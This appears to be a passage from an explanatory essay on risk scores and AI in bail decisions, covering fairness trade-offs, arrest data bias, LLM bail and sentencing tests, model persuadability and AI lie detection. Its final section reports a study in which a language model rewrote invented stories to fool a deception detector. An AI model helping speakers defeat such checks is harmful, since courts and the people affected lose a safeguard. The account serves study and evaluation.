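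*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives a more general proof, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. It covers three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, people who will have a new arrest must get the same average score in both groups, and people who won't must also get the same average score in both groups. No scoring method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

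The reason is that calibration requires a group's average score to equal its base rate, *p*. If *x* is the average score of people who will have a new arrest and *y* is the average score of everyone else, then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, or equivalently (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*(1 − *x*). If *p* differs between the groups but *x* and *y* don't, the equation can hold for both only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction.

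### What the proofs leave open

The result applies to anyone who estimates risk, including a judge who uses no software. It doesn't establish which kind of equality matters most, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan deliberately made no recommendation. It also isn't a justification for every gap, however large, because the size of the gap depends partly on how accurate the tool is and where officials set the cut-off.

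Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward to the white rate, while keeping precision equal, would require the tool to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, instead of 28%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let precision differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. That would make the false positive rates more equal, but two people with the same score could get different labels because of their race.

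Officials can also do a lot about unfairness without changing the tool, because the decision framework determines what happens to the people it flags. Suppose a county jailed everyone with a higher-risk score for 30 days and released everyone else. At the Broward error rates, among defendants who would have stayed out of trouble, Black defendants would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants. If the county sent the flagged people extra court reminders instead, the error rates would be just as unequal, but the errors would do far less harm.

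### Rearrest and crime

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute treated a new arrest as if it were a new crime. Many offenders escape arrest, and some people who are arrested are innocent. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

This matters for fairness if police are more likely to catch people from one group. Suppose that 30% of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods carry illegal drugs again. In one neighbourhood, police search people often and catch half of those carrying drugs. In the other, they catch a sixth. The rearrest rates are 15% and 5%, although people in both neighbourhoods behaved the same way. A tool that predicts 15% and 5% will look perfectly calibrated, because researchers check it against those same arrests.

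Policing affects the criminal record too. Suppose the man with the laptop bag, now 24 again, has a pending charge because police stopped him on the street and found a small amount of drugs. Without that stop, his PSA score for a new arrest would be 2 instead of 4. His missed-court score would still be 4, because removing the 1 point for a pending charge isn't enough to lower it.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) cite ample research in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* showing that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, where police go looking for offenders. Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023) report in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* that earlier work by Fogliato's group found that errors in as little as 4% to 7% of arrest data could be enough to produce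 statistically significant bias against Black defendants in COMPAS.

The objection is much weaker for missed court dates. Courts record these themselves, so the count doesn't depend on how many officers patrol a neighbourhood, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that use this outcome. The PSA's missed-court score still includes pending charges and convictions, which policing can affect. But if those points exaggerated the risk for Black defendants, a validation study could detect it, because Black defendants would miss court less often than white defendants with the same score. If the study used new arrests instead, the same bias could affect both the score and the data used to check it.

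Police have less discretion about whether to make an arrest for violent crime, and surveys of victims suggest a racial mix of violent offenders roughly like the one in arrest data. Fogliato and colleagues examined arrest rates in nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one victim and one offender, each of them Black or white. Within a state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates.

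The usual objection predicts the opposite. Much of the difference arose because arrest rates were lower in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into solving less serious violence against Black victims, or that people in heavily policed communities may be less willing to cooperate with police. When the researchers tried to isolate the effect of an offender's race, its size and even its direction depended on which crimes they included.

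So new arrests for violence may, if anything, understate some Black defendants' reoffending. Arrests are still a rough measure, because arrest rates varied a lot between places and types of offence, and the researchers warn that tools could severely underestimate the risk from sex offenders. The study also covers only crimes that police knew about. Even with a better outcome measure, the racial gap remains. ProPublica found that COMPAS's separate violence score was about twice as likely to wrongly put Black defendants in a higher-risk category as white defendants.

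The objection seems strongest against scores that predict any new arrest, including arrests for drugs and minor offences, as COMPAS's general score and the PSA's new-arrest scale do. A judge has more reason to trust a comparison between Black and white defendants when it comes from a score that predicts missed court dates.

### Evidence from other tools

COMPAS in one county has had far more attention than any other instrument. Desmarais and colleagues reviewed studies of pretrial tools and found that, where the studies had checked, the tools generally predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups. In three comparisons, they predicted notably less well for defendants of colour, although the reviewers still rated the results fair to good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that this research mostly doesn't compare false positive rates, so it could miss the kind of inequality ProPublica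 found.

A later evaluation of Indiana's pretrial tool, *Differential Prediction and Disparate Impact* (Lowder, Diaz and colleagues, 2022), also found that the tool predicted less well for Black defendants than for white ones.

Unequal accuracy doesn't necessarily lead to unequal treatment, since judges may ignore the score or may already have been treating people unequally. In *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments*, Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024) found 21 studies, all from the United States, of how the tools affected racial gaps in actual or simulated decisions. Ten found that using a tool neither created nor worsened a racial gap, eight found that it narrowed the gap or would have if judges or officials had followed it, and three found that it made treatment less equal. In one of those three, white probationers with low scores received longer sentences than Black probationers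 with similar scores.

This is fairly reassuring, but the studies aren't very good. Lawson and colleagues rated only six of the 21 as strong, and eight as weak. The two that found harm to Black defendants were both weak, but so were six of the 18 that found no harm. Some courts seemed to choose which defendants to assess, which could easily distort the results. Most of the research compared only Black and white people, and few studies covered sentencing.

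A finding of no effect also doesn't mean that outcomes were equal across racial groups. Seven of the ten studies in that group found racial gaps before the tool was introduced, afterwards, or both. In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2021), Desmarais, Monahan and Austin argue that tools can reduce detention for both people of colour and white people when judges use them. That would benefit both groups, but if their detention rates fall by the same proportion, the ratio between those rates will stay the same.

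### Compared with judges

A court that gives up its tool goes back to judges' own estimates of risk, which may also be biased. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments and studies of real cases in which judges or jurors appeared to treat people from other groups worse than people from their own. In one of the studies that Lawson and colleagues reviewed, non-white and Hispanic defendants were 40% more likely than white defendants to be in jail before trial, and 10% less likely to be released without having to pay. Both gaps shrank after the court adopted a version of Ohio's pretrial tool.

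Data from Prince William County, Virginia, allow a more direct comparison between the tool and judges, although these judges had the tool's recommendations. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues studied 1,990 defendants from 2016 to 2019. The tool recommended detention for 19% of Black defendants and 7% of white defendants, while judges detained 59% and 45%. The gap in percentage points was slightly larger for the judges, but the relative gap was larger for the tool. It was 2.7 times as likely to recommend detention for Black defendants as for white defendants, whereas judges were 1.3 times as likely to detain them. The judges' ratio was lower mostly because they detained so many people of both races.

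The researchers estimate that judges' wrongful detention rate was 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.7% for white defendants. The tool almost never recommended detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, but how well it identified people who would have missed court or reoffended differed by race. These estimates need caution because the researchers had no records of what defendants did after release. They instead used a statistical model that treats the recommendation and the judge's decision as two imperfect signs of what each person would have done.

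According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the machine-learning model in the New York simulation could reduce missed court dates or jailing while also reducing racial disparities. But even an impartial tool can have unequal results if judges depart from its advice more often for one group than another.

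## Can AI weigh the circumstances of an arrest?

Two 30-year-old men come before the same judge, both charged with misdemeanor assault. Each has one old misdemeanor conviction, no other open case and no missed court dates. One shoved a stranger in a pharmacy queue, and the other shoved his partner in their kitchen and told her he would kill her if she left him.

The PSA gives the two men identical results. Both score 2 for risk of missing court and 2 for risk of a new arrest, and both have 3 points towards the violence flag, which requires 4. The tool uses only one fact about the event itself, whether the charge counts as violent, and both charges do.

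Few judges would treat the two men the same way. The man from the pharmacy will probably never see the stranger again, but the other man knows where his partner will be tonight. The judge can order the second man to stay away from her and sleep somewhere else, which would be pointless for the first.

### Why a checklist leaves these facts out

Many of the details that make an arrest alarming are rare. In a hypothetical county that releases 5,000 people a year, 10% of them are arrested again before trial, and a particular kind of threat appears in one file in 200, or 25 a year. If the threat made no difference to the risk, two or three of those 25 people would be arrested again, and if it doubled the risk, about five would. But even if it made no difference, five or more would be arrested again about 10% of the time by chance, so a year of data couldn't show whether the threat should add points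 to a risk score. A national data set would have more cases, but it would help only if courts had recorded the threat in a form that a computer could count.

These details are also hard to list in advance. A checklist needs questions that a clerk can answer with yes or no, such as whether the defendant threatened anyone. If the man in the queue told the stranger to watch his back, the answer is yes for both men. A narrower question about threats to kill a partner would distinguish them, but it would miss a man who threatens his partner by silently leaving a bullet on the kitchen table.

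People often dispute the circumstances of an arrest. Court records show whether someone missed a hearing, but the only evidence that a man threatened his partner may be her word. He may deny it, and she may take it back the next day. The PSA already counts some accusations, as current and pending charges, but a charge at least has a legal definition and somebody had to decide to bring it.

### The officer's paragraph

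A language model doesn't need anyone to write the questions in advance. Given the probable cause affidavit from the kitchen case, it could identify the threat, note that the couple live together, and list questions the judge may want to ask, such as whether the man has a gun or somewhere else to stay. This would help a judge with forty files to get through, even if the model made no recommendation.

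But the case file may contain very little about the arrest. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes how judges made the first bail decision in four Utah counties where the researchers ran a trial of the PSA. The judge worked from an online file and decided at the same time whether the officer had probable cause. There was no hearing, so neither the defendant nor any lawyer could speak. The file held the charges, the affidavit, any criminal history the judge chose to look up and, in some cases, the PSA. The affidavit almost always came from the arresting officer and described the arrest in a paragraph or two.

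The officer writes the affidavit to justify the arrest. Under *Gerstein v. Pugh*, a 1975 Supreme Court decision, a judge must check soon after a warrantless arrest that there was good reason for it, and the affidavit supplies the reasons. It may contain no evidence against the arrest and nothing about whether the arrested person is likely to return to court.

In the case of the man with the laptop bag, the affidavit might describe a broken window, a man standing next to it at night, and a bag that didn't belong to him. The officer could leave out what he said about his cousin without writing anything she knew to be false. A language model reading the affidavit would not know that he had given an explanation. Neither would a judge who read only the file, but at a live hearing the judge could ask him.

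Imai and colleagues used a language model more modestly, to convert each affidavit into numbers so that their statistical analysis could account for what the judge had read. The model gave no advice, and an error would have affected a research estimate rather than someone's bail.

### When software drafts the account

Where police use Axon's Draft One or similar software, it may have written part of the police account. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 tasks for which police in England and Wales could use language models, and 17 risks. In one example, a model adds something to a witness statement. The addition could make a weak case look strong enough to bring a charge, or wreck a strong case if the defence spots it and uses it to cast doubt on an honest witness.

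The usual safeguard is that an officer checks the draft. Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, tried a tool that transcribed calls and drafted summaries and reports, and has since stopped using it. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) discusses this example and gives a reason to doubt the safeguard. An officer won't remember a whole conversation well enough to correct the transcript, and comparing it with the recording takes a long time. The transcript's accuracy can also depend heavily on the speaker's accent and on whether she is crying, as the woman in the kitchen may well have been.

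Software that interprets body-camera footage could introduce other errors. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) identifies the worst for a suspect as reporting aggression that the evidence doesn't support and attributing somebody else's threat to the suspect. Either could easily happen in a crowded pharmacy. With shouting or crowd noise, scores for identifying events were only 37.8 to 49.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and invented events.

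To challenge such a claim, the man would need to know that software had generated it, which part of the footage it came from, which version of the model was used and how often that model is wrong. He is unlikely to know any of this at a bail hearing the next day. If the court used a second language model to advise the judge, that model would treat the first one's mistake as part of the officer's sworn account.

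### Tests on bail and sentencing cases

Researchers have tested language models on written cases, mostly from outside the United States. In *Judging by Appearances?*, Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested four small models that process both images and text (LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL, Idefics3 and InternVL3.5). They took bail cases from Indian courts, translated them from Hindi, removed sentences that might reveal the outcome, and paired them with unrelated mugshots of Black and white men and women from Illinois prisons. The models had to answer yes or no to granting bail.

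Over 3,316 test cases, the models agreed with the Indian judges between 42% and 58% of the time. The paper's other figures imply that the judges granted bail in about 63% of the cases, so a program that always granted bail would have agreed with them more often than any of the four models did. When Qwen2.5-VL refused bail, the judge had also refused it in about 38% of cases. That is almost the same as the judges' overall refusal rate, so the model's refusals were almost no help in predicting the judge's decision. The models also reported high confidence in about 68% of the cases where they wrongly refused bail.

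The four models did better after the researchers trained them on past decisions and gave them three similar cases with each new one. The best result was 76%, from LLaVA-NeXT. The race of the person in the photograph made little difference, and men did slightly worse than women. All four were much smaller than the leading models of 2025, so these results are weak evidence of what the best models can do.

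In *LLMs on Trial*, a study of sentencing, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or wealth, the level of the court, or whether the trial was broadcast online. They left out cases where the detail could legally matter, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case, so a fair judge would give every version of a case the same sentence. Sixteen models, including Chinese and American ones, then gave a sentence for each version.

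Changing an irrelevant detail changed the sentence in roughly one case in six, even with the models set to give the least random answers. Some of this is noise, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. To check for bias as well, the researchers tested whether the changes tended to go in one direction. They tested 96 values for each model, and at the looser of their two thresholds about ten would look significant by chance. Fourteen of the 15 models in the main test had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age had one in a single model. Where the defendant's sex had an effect, women generally got shorter sentences.

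With so many cases, even a small bias could be statistically significant, so these results don't show that the biases were large. The models' overall inaccuracy is more worrying. Their sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average, and the researchers describe the models' sentences as generally several times harsher.

Most of the 16 models were small or medium-sized and didn't reason step by step before answering, so today's leading models may do better. But the newer models in the study were no less biased than the older ones, and a reasoning model from DeepSeek didn't have significantly fewer problems than the rest.

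*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), a smaller study, compared models with people. Liu gave short fictional stories to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking), aiming for ten usable answers each time. In one story, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. People rate the student's character about half a point higher on a nine-point scale if the classmate breaks it, although she did the same thing in both versions. The models' ratings rose by 0.5 to 1.9 points. Arrest reports often involve a victim too, and a model that rates victims more highly may also recommend harsher treatment of defendants, but Liu didn't test this.

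The defendant's status mostly affected the models' sentences less than it affects people's. In earlier research, people gave a high-status defendant a sentence about eight months longer than a low-status one. In Liu's story, either a doctor or a receptionist stole from patients. DeepSeek gave the doctor about a year more than the receptionist, while the ChatGPT and Gemini models gave sentences that differed by no more than about three months in either direction. Claude gave no usable answers.

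The answers also varied a lot from one attempt to the next. When Liu asked for the likelihood of a death sentence on a scale from 1 to 10, the ratings ranged from 3 to 9. Ten answers to one story can't show how a model would respond to a different story about a doctor. The companies behind all five models have since released newer ones.

### How much depends on the advocate

At a bail hearing, a prosecutor may argue against a defence lawyer who met the client ten minutes earlier. If a language model advised the judge, its advice might depend on which lawyer made the better case. Earlier research, such as Posner and Saran (2025), examined how accurately models answer legal questions. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's answer depends on who is arguing.

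They used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. None was a bail decision. Four models wrote arguments for both sides: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twenty versions of various models then acted as the judge. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so if the quality of the argument made no difference, each advocate should have won about half the time. Their measure is the distance from half:

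Persuadability = |wins for one advocate − wins for the other| ÷ (2 × number of cases)

If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, the score is (75 − 25) ÷ 200, or 0.25. The highest possible score is 0.5, which means the same advocate always wins. The table shows these scores as win rates for six of the judges, along with the results of two follow-up tests.

| Model acting as judge | Strongest advocate's win rate against the weakest | Changed its answer after reading one side's argument | Changed its answer when the two sides swapped order |
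|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the follow-up tests) | 67% | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning version | 87% | 74% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning version | 82% | 93% | 26% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 82% | 58% |

Some openness to persuasion is desirable in a judge, especially in hard cases like these. But even with the three leading models as judges, the strongest advocate beat the weakest about 70% of the time, although the two had the better side equally often.

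A decision shouldn't depend on which argument came first. Some of the changes in the last column are probably random. Without any arguments, Gemini gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two attempts could disagree in up to 15% of cases, more than the 11% in the table. Claude gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so randomness alone probably can't explain its 18%.

GPT-5 nano scored as the hardest judge to persuade, seemingly because it couldn't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. Swapping the order of the arguments changed its answer more than half the time, so a court that compared models only by the first column could choose the worst one in the table.

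The test with one side's argument comes closest to a bail decision based on a police file. Each model first decided a case from a neutral summary, then read an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. The three leading models mostly kept their answers, while DeepSeek and Qwen usually changed theirs. This matters because, as Suttle and Lillis point out, courts may prefer models like DeepSeek and Qwen for security, since they can run them on their own computers.

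Even the steadier models may do worse with an affidavit. In the experiment, they could compare the argument with a neutral account of the facts, but in an affidavit the account of the facts comes from the police. Claude also changed its answer in 55% of cases, rather than 11%, when it could see its earlier answer and the user replied with the argument. A judge who disagreed with its first recommendation might therefore easily get a different one by saying so.

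These were leading models when the researchers ran the main experiment, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer ones. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro so quickly that the researchers had to use its successor for the follow-up tests.

### What counts as the right answer

Basu and colleagues report 76% accuracy, meaning that the model agreed with Indian judges in 76% of cases. In some of the other 24%, the judge may have been wrong. A model trained on past decisions learns to predict what judges did, including anything they did badly. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the models whose sentences came closest to those judges actually gave also tended to show more bias.

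Imitating judges can still be useful, since the New York model that copied the judges' usual pattern did better than the judges themselves. But imitation can't correct a mistake that most judges make, such as giving too much weight to the current charge.

A developer could instead train a model on what people did after release, but nobody knows what the people in jail would have done. This is called the selective labels problem, and it is probably worst for the facts that alarm judges most. Suppose 100 files contain a threat like the one in the kitchen, and judges jail 80 of the men. Of the 20 they release, 3 miss a court date. Before training a model, the developer has to decide how to treat the 80 men whose outcomes are unknown.

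*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compares five ways of doing this. "Label indeterminacy" means that the correct outcome for these cases is unknown, so any answer the developer gives the model rests on an assumption that nobody can check. The table applies the five methods to the invented example.

| What the developer does with the 80 men in jail | What this assumes | Rate of missed court dates the model learns from |
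|---|---|---|
| Keeps the court record, which shows that they all appeared | They would have come to court anyway | 3% |
| Counts them all as missing court | The judges were right about every one of them | 83% |
| Leaves them out | The 20 released men are typical of all 100 | 15% |
| Leaves them out, but gives more weight to released men who resemble them | The data include everything that influenced the judges | 15%, unless the data show how the two groups differ |
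| Gives them the outcomes of similar people who were free | The developer can tell who is similar | Depends on who counts as similar |

Court records can mislead a model about who would miss court if released. Steging and Zbiegień used 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020, in which only 0.01% of people whom judges refused bail missed court, because they were in jail and guards could bring them. People who hadn't paid their bail, or had paid only part of it, appeared 99.3% of the time, mostly for the same reason. A model trained on these records would learn that the people judges worried about most were the most reliable. Counting them all as missing court makes the opposite mistake by treating every past decision to jail someone as proof that the person was dangerous to release. If judges then followed the model, their decisions would be used to train the next model.

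The researchers trained three standard statistical models with each method. The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice of model did, although leaving people out and reweighting the rest gave almost the same results. None of the models predicted well. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect, they scored about 10 or 11 for people whose behaviour was known. For people whose behaviour was not known, there is nothing to check the predictions against, so accuracy can't show which method is best.

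A defendant can't check a developer's assumptions. He can ask the court to correct a record that wrongly lists a missed date, but if the developer has assumed that men like him would have missed court, he has no way to prove that they would have turned up.

Steging and Zbiegień didn't test language models. A general-purpose language model can give advice without special training on bail records, so its developer may never have to choose one of the five methods. But a court checking whether the advice was good would have to compare it with what happened in past cases, and would then face the same choice about the people in jail.

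## Why is it hard for AI to judge whether someone is telling the truth?

Suppose a man with a laptop bag says it belongs to his cousin, but a neighbour has told the police that, from her flat across the street, she saw him break a car window. A judge who reads both statements will want to know whom to believe. But either of them could be wrong without lying. The neighbour, for example, may sincerely believe she saw him when she saw somebody else.

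### The parts of credibility

Whether a judge should believe a witness depends on her honesty, what she could see or hear, her memory, any motive to slant her account, and how well the account fits the other evidence. Software can help with some of these much more than with others.

| Part of credibility | What software could check in this case | What it couldn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Nothing directly | Whether the man and the neighbour believe what they said |
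| Perception | The distance from her window and the street lighting | Whether she looked out before or after the glass broke |
| Memory | Whether her account changed between the emergency call and her written statement | Which version is right |
| Motive | Court records of an earlier dispute between them | Whether the dispute affected what she said |
| Fit with other evidence | The time of her call against a doorbell video, or the laptop's serial number against a receipt in the cousin's name | Whether the cousin lent him the bag |

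A language model could be most useful for comparing statements and records across a long file and listing where they conflict. But a conflict doesn't show which account is wrong. If a woman takes back her accusation, software could easily find the contradiction, but it couldn't tell whether she lied the first time or was too frightened to repeat the truth. Agreement can also mislead, for instance when two officers' reports match because one copied the other.

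Lie detectors test only whether people believe what they say. *Deception detection with machine learning* (Constâncio, Tsunoda and colleagues, 2023), a review of 81 studies, defines lying as an intentional act, so a false statement that the speaker believes doesn't count. Even a perfect lie detector would therefore pass a neighbour who honestly mistook one man for another.

Most experiments on lie detection also leave out the most useful information. According to one leading theory of deception, the best ways to catch a lie are evidence and confessions, and Markowitz and Levine (2026) point out in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* that their tests offered neither. The person or program being tested gets a statement and nothing to check it against. Constâncio and colleagues report that people in this situation are right about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. An AI detector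 has to beat 54% to be better than the average person. Police experience doesn't significantly improve people's accuracy, according to research summarised by Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*.

### No reliable outward sign

A detector that has only a statement or a video to work from needs signs that differ between liars and honest people. A large 2003 review by DePaulo and colleagues, which Markowitz and Levine cite, found that most such signs are faint and unreliable. Deception researchers who answered a recent survey had a low opinion of the once-popular theory that very brief facial expressions reveal liars' hidden emotions.

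*LegalEye* (Baldivas, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for detecting lies in court videos. The system leaves these expressions out, and the paper cites a study in which only about 22% of participants showed any. Other signs weren't obvious in the paper's own English clips either. The average pitch of the voice was 162.8 hertz in clips the researchers labelled deceptive and 163.3 hertz in those they labelled truthful. "Um", "uh", "know" and "like" were the four most common words in both groups.

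Honest people can look dishonest. A man who has spent the night in a cell and may lose his job has good reason to sweat and stammer, whether or not he is lying. The polygraph, which police in Berkeley, California, introduced in 1921, has the same weakness. It records bodily changes linked to emotion, and an operator decides whether they mean that the person lied. Constâncio and colleagues mention people who were wrongly marked as liars by a polygraph test and cleared by later investigations.

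The signs of lying may also vary between countries. *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared contestants on four national versions of a television game show in which people pretend to have someone else's job. The Americans had more marked hand movements, and the Vietnamese had more marked pauses. The evidence is thin, with only 66 Vietnamese clips, but a court with many immigrant defendants would have to worry about which pattern its software relied on.

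The best-supported sign of honesty is the amount of detail in what a person says, which tends to be higher in honest accounts. But defence lawyers usually tell their clients to say as little as possible about the alleged offence at a bail hearing, because prosecutors may later use what they say against them. A detector that treated short, vague answers as suspicious would penalise people for taking this advice.

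A related theory, the verifiability approach, suggests that liars avoid details that somebody could check. Researchers who use it only need to know whether a detail could be checked, but a court can have someone check it. If the man gives his cousin's name and number, a phone call is likely to reveal more than an analysis of how he phrased his answer.

### Staged lies and lies labelled by verdict

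To train a lie detector, developers need statements they know to be false, and the easiest way to get them is to ask people to lie. The collections that Huang and colleagues describe include volunteers who gave false descriptions of pictures or false opinions of other people, and game-show contestants who made up stories. None of them risked jail if they were not believed. Some tests also involve very few people. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, criticise a lie detector for online job interviews whose developers reported high accuracy in a study of four participants.

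Real testimony has real stakes, but usually nobody knows for certain which parts of it are false. LegalEye collected courtroom and interview videos from YouTube, mostly of defendants and witnesses, and compared each statement with the verdict. When speakers talked about something unrelated to the case, it labelled the clip deceptive if a court had found them guilty and truthful if not. The reasoning was that a guilty person who chats normally is hiding an emotion.

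Because the videos are labelled by verdict, a guilty man counts as a liar even when he is telling the truth. The label can also depend on which court's verdict is used. The videos include the case of O. J. Simpson, whom a criminal jury acquitted of two killings and a civil jury later held responsible for them, so the same denial could be labelled truthful or deceptive. A system trained on these labels will also learn any prejudice that shaped the verdicts.

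LegalEye's reported accuracy was 97% for English, 85% for Spanish and 86% for Tagalog, a language of the Philippines. The English version used clips of 255 people, averaging about 25 seconds each. Measures of facial movement and emotion alone, averaged over each clip, were enough for about 97% accuracy, while the words alone gave only 65%.

Facial signs of lying have proved weak elsewhere, so the system may well have learned to detect something other than lying. People who have been convicted, or are about to be, may simply look sadder, and some of the videos date from after the verdict. The people who cut the clips also knew which were supposed to be deceptive. The team tried several ways of combining face, voice and words and reported the best results, which tends to make a system look better than it is. Baldivas and colleagues acknowledge that verdicts can be wrong and that LegalEye needs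 testing on independent recordings. They don't consider it suitable for decisions during a trial, but recommend it for pre-trial interviews, partly to predict how a witness will come across in court. That could be useful to a lawyer, but a witness who comes across badly may still be telling the truth.

### From one setting to another

The studies that Constâncio and colleagues reviewed reported accuracy from 51% to 100%, with 19 of them above 90%. A court should care less about such a figure than about how accurate the detector is on people and situations that were not in its training data.

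Huang and colleagues tested whether their own system, DecepGPT, could detect lies. It analyses video and sound and writes a short report on the signs it found. It correctly judged 87.8% of the clips in a well-known set of 121 courtroom clips. But only 56 people appear in those clips, and the researchers don't say whether clips of the same person could be in both the training and the test data. If so, the system might have recognised faces from training instead of detecting lies.

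The researchers compared two ways of testing DecepGPT on three other collections. In the first, they trained it on part of a collection and tested it on the rest. In the second, they trained it on two of the collections and tested it on the third.

| Test collection | Accuracy after training on the same collection | Accuracy after training on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up stories on a game show | 73% | 63% |
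| False descriptions of pictures in a laboratory | 63% | 60% |
| False opinions of other people in a laboratory | 61% | 57% |

The average in the second test was about 60%, better than the usual human figure but far below 87.8%. Rival systems built for the task did worse, at about 53% to 54%.

DecepGPT was also less accurate when it was tested on people from a different country. On the game show about false jobs, its accuracy was 62.6% when it was trained and tested on contestants from the same country, and 57.7% when the countries differed. Both scores may be lower than a program would get by always answering "lying". Two-thirds of the contestants were lying, so such a program would have been right about 67% of the time if the test clips had the same mix.

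A bail hearing would be another new setting, with different questions, a worse camera and much higher stakes. The system's written report could also make a wrong answer more convincing. The researchers hope the report will let people inspect the system's reasoning. But in one failure they describe, the system cited signs that weren't in the video, and a judge would have to watch the recording again to notice.

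### Language models as lie detectors

General-purpose language models haven't done better. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old Google model. The studies used more than 19,000 simulated judges, according to a university news release, *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?* (Higley, 2025). Telling the model to act as, say, an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference to its accuracy.

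The model was most accurate, at 57.7%, when people talked about their feelings towards friends, and it classified 71.7% of those statements as true. But it classified more than three quarters of the people who had been questioned about cheating as liars. In one of the studies, it correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths.

The model's worst result came from a set of interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. When the mix of honest and dishonest people matched the real one, the model was right only 15.9% of the time, probably because most of the people interviewed were honest and it labeled most of them liars. A detector that labels nearly everyone a liar can seem good at catching liars.

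In August 2026, Markowitz and Levine published a larger study with newer models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They took 700 statements from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, two sets of interviews about cheating, and the courtroom clips that DecepGPT also used. Each model judged every statement twice under each of seven theories of deception, for a total of 39,200 judgments. The first time, it had only a summary of the theory. The second time, a search system also supplied relevant passages from the theory's main texts.

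The models were right 54.5% of the time with the extra reading and 54.6% without it, almost exactly the human figure. About 59% of the 700 statements were true, so a program that always answered "true" would have beaten the models' average.

The theories did change how often the models rated people as truthful. Under truth-default theory, which holds that most people are honest most of the time, the models rated 88% of all the statements as true, compared with 32% under the verifiability approach. The same happened with the courtroom clips. With passages on truth-default theory, the models rated 83% of the speakers as truthful and were right 58% of the time. With passages on interpersonal deception theory, which treats lying as a strategic exchange between two people, they rated 32% of the same speakers as truthful and were right 61% of the time. Whoever wrote the instructions for a court's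 model could therefore change how often it rated people as truthful without making it noticeably more accurate.

A 2025 study by Miah and colleagues, which Markowitz and Levine summarise, looks more promising. Language models were nearly 80% accurate on the courtroom clips, but only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. The clips have been public since 2015, so some of the models may have read about the trials and recalled the verdicts. Miah and colleagues also got better results when they showed the models labelled examples first, which the later study didn't do.

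None of these experiments used the leading models of autumn 2026. A stronger model would probably be better at comparing a statement with a case file. It is less clear that it would be better at judging a statement on its own, because a short denial may contain nothing that distinguishes a liar from an honest person.

### Speakers who adapt

A risk score based on old convictions is hard to manipulate because the defendant can't change his record, but he can change what he says. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) used 243 true personal stories and 262 invented ones to test whether a language model could help liars get past a detector. (Bennett Kleinberg is not the Kleinberg of the New York bail study.)

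A simple detector based on word counts classified 64% of the stories correctly. When the language model rewrote the invented stories using some information about how that detector worked, accuracy fell to 51%, no better than guessing. When the rewriting was meant to fool human readers instead, the detector's accuracy was 63%. A more advanced detector fell from 78% to 71% under one kind of rewriting, but the researchers didn't try an attack designed for it. People who judged the stories by their level of detail did slightly better than chance on the originals, but no better than chance after the model rewrote the lies to fool such readers.

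A court that wants to use an AI lie detector has to decide whether to reveal how it works. A defendant accused of lying needs that information to challenge the accusation, but it could also help the next defendant fool the detector. If the court keeps the method secret, an honest person has little chance of showing that the result is wrong.

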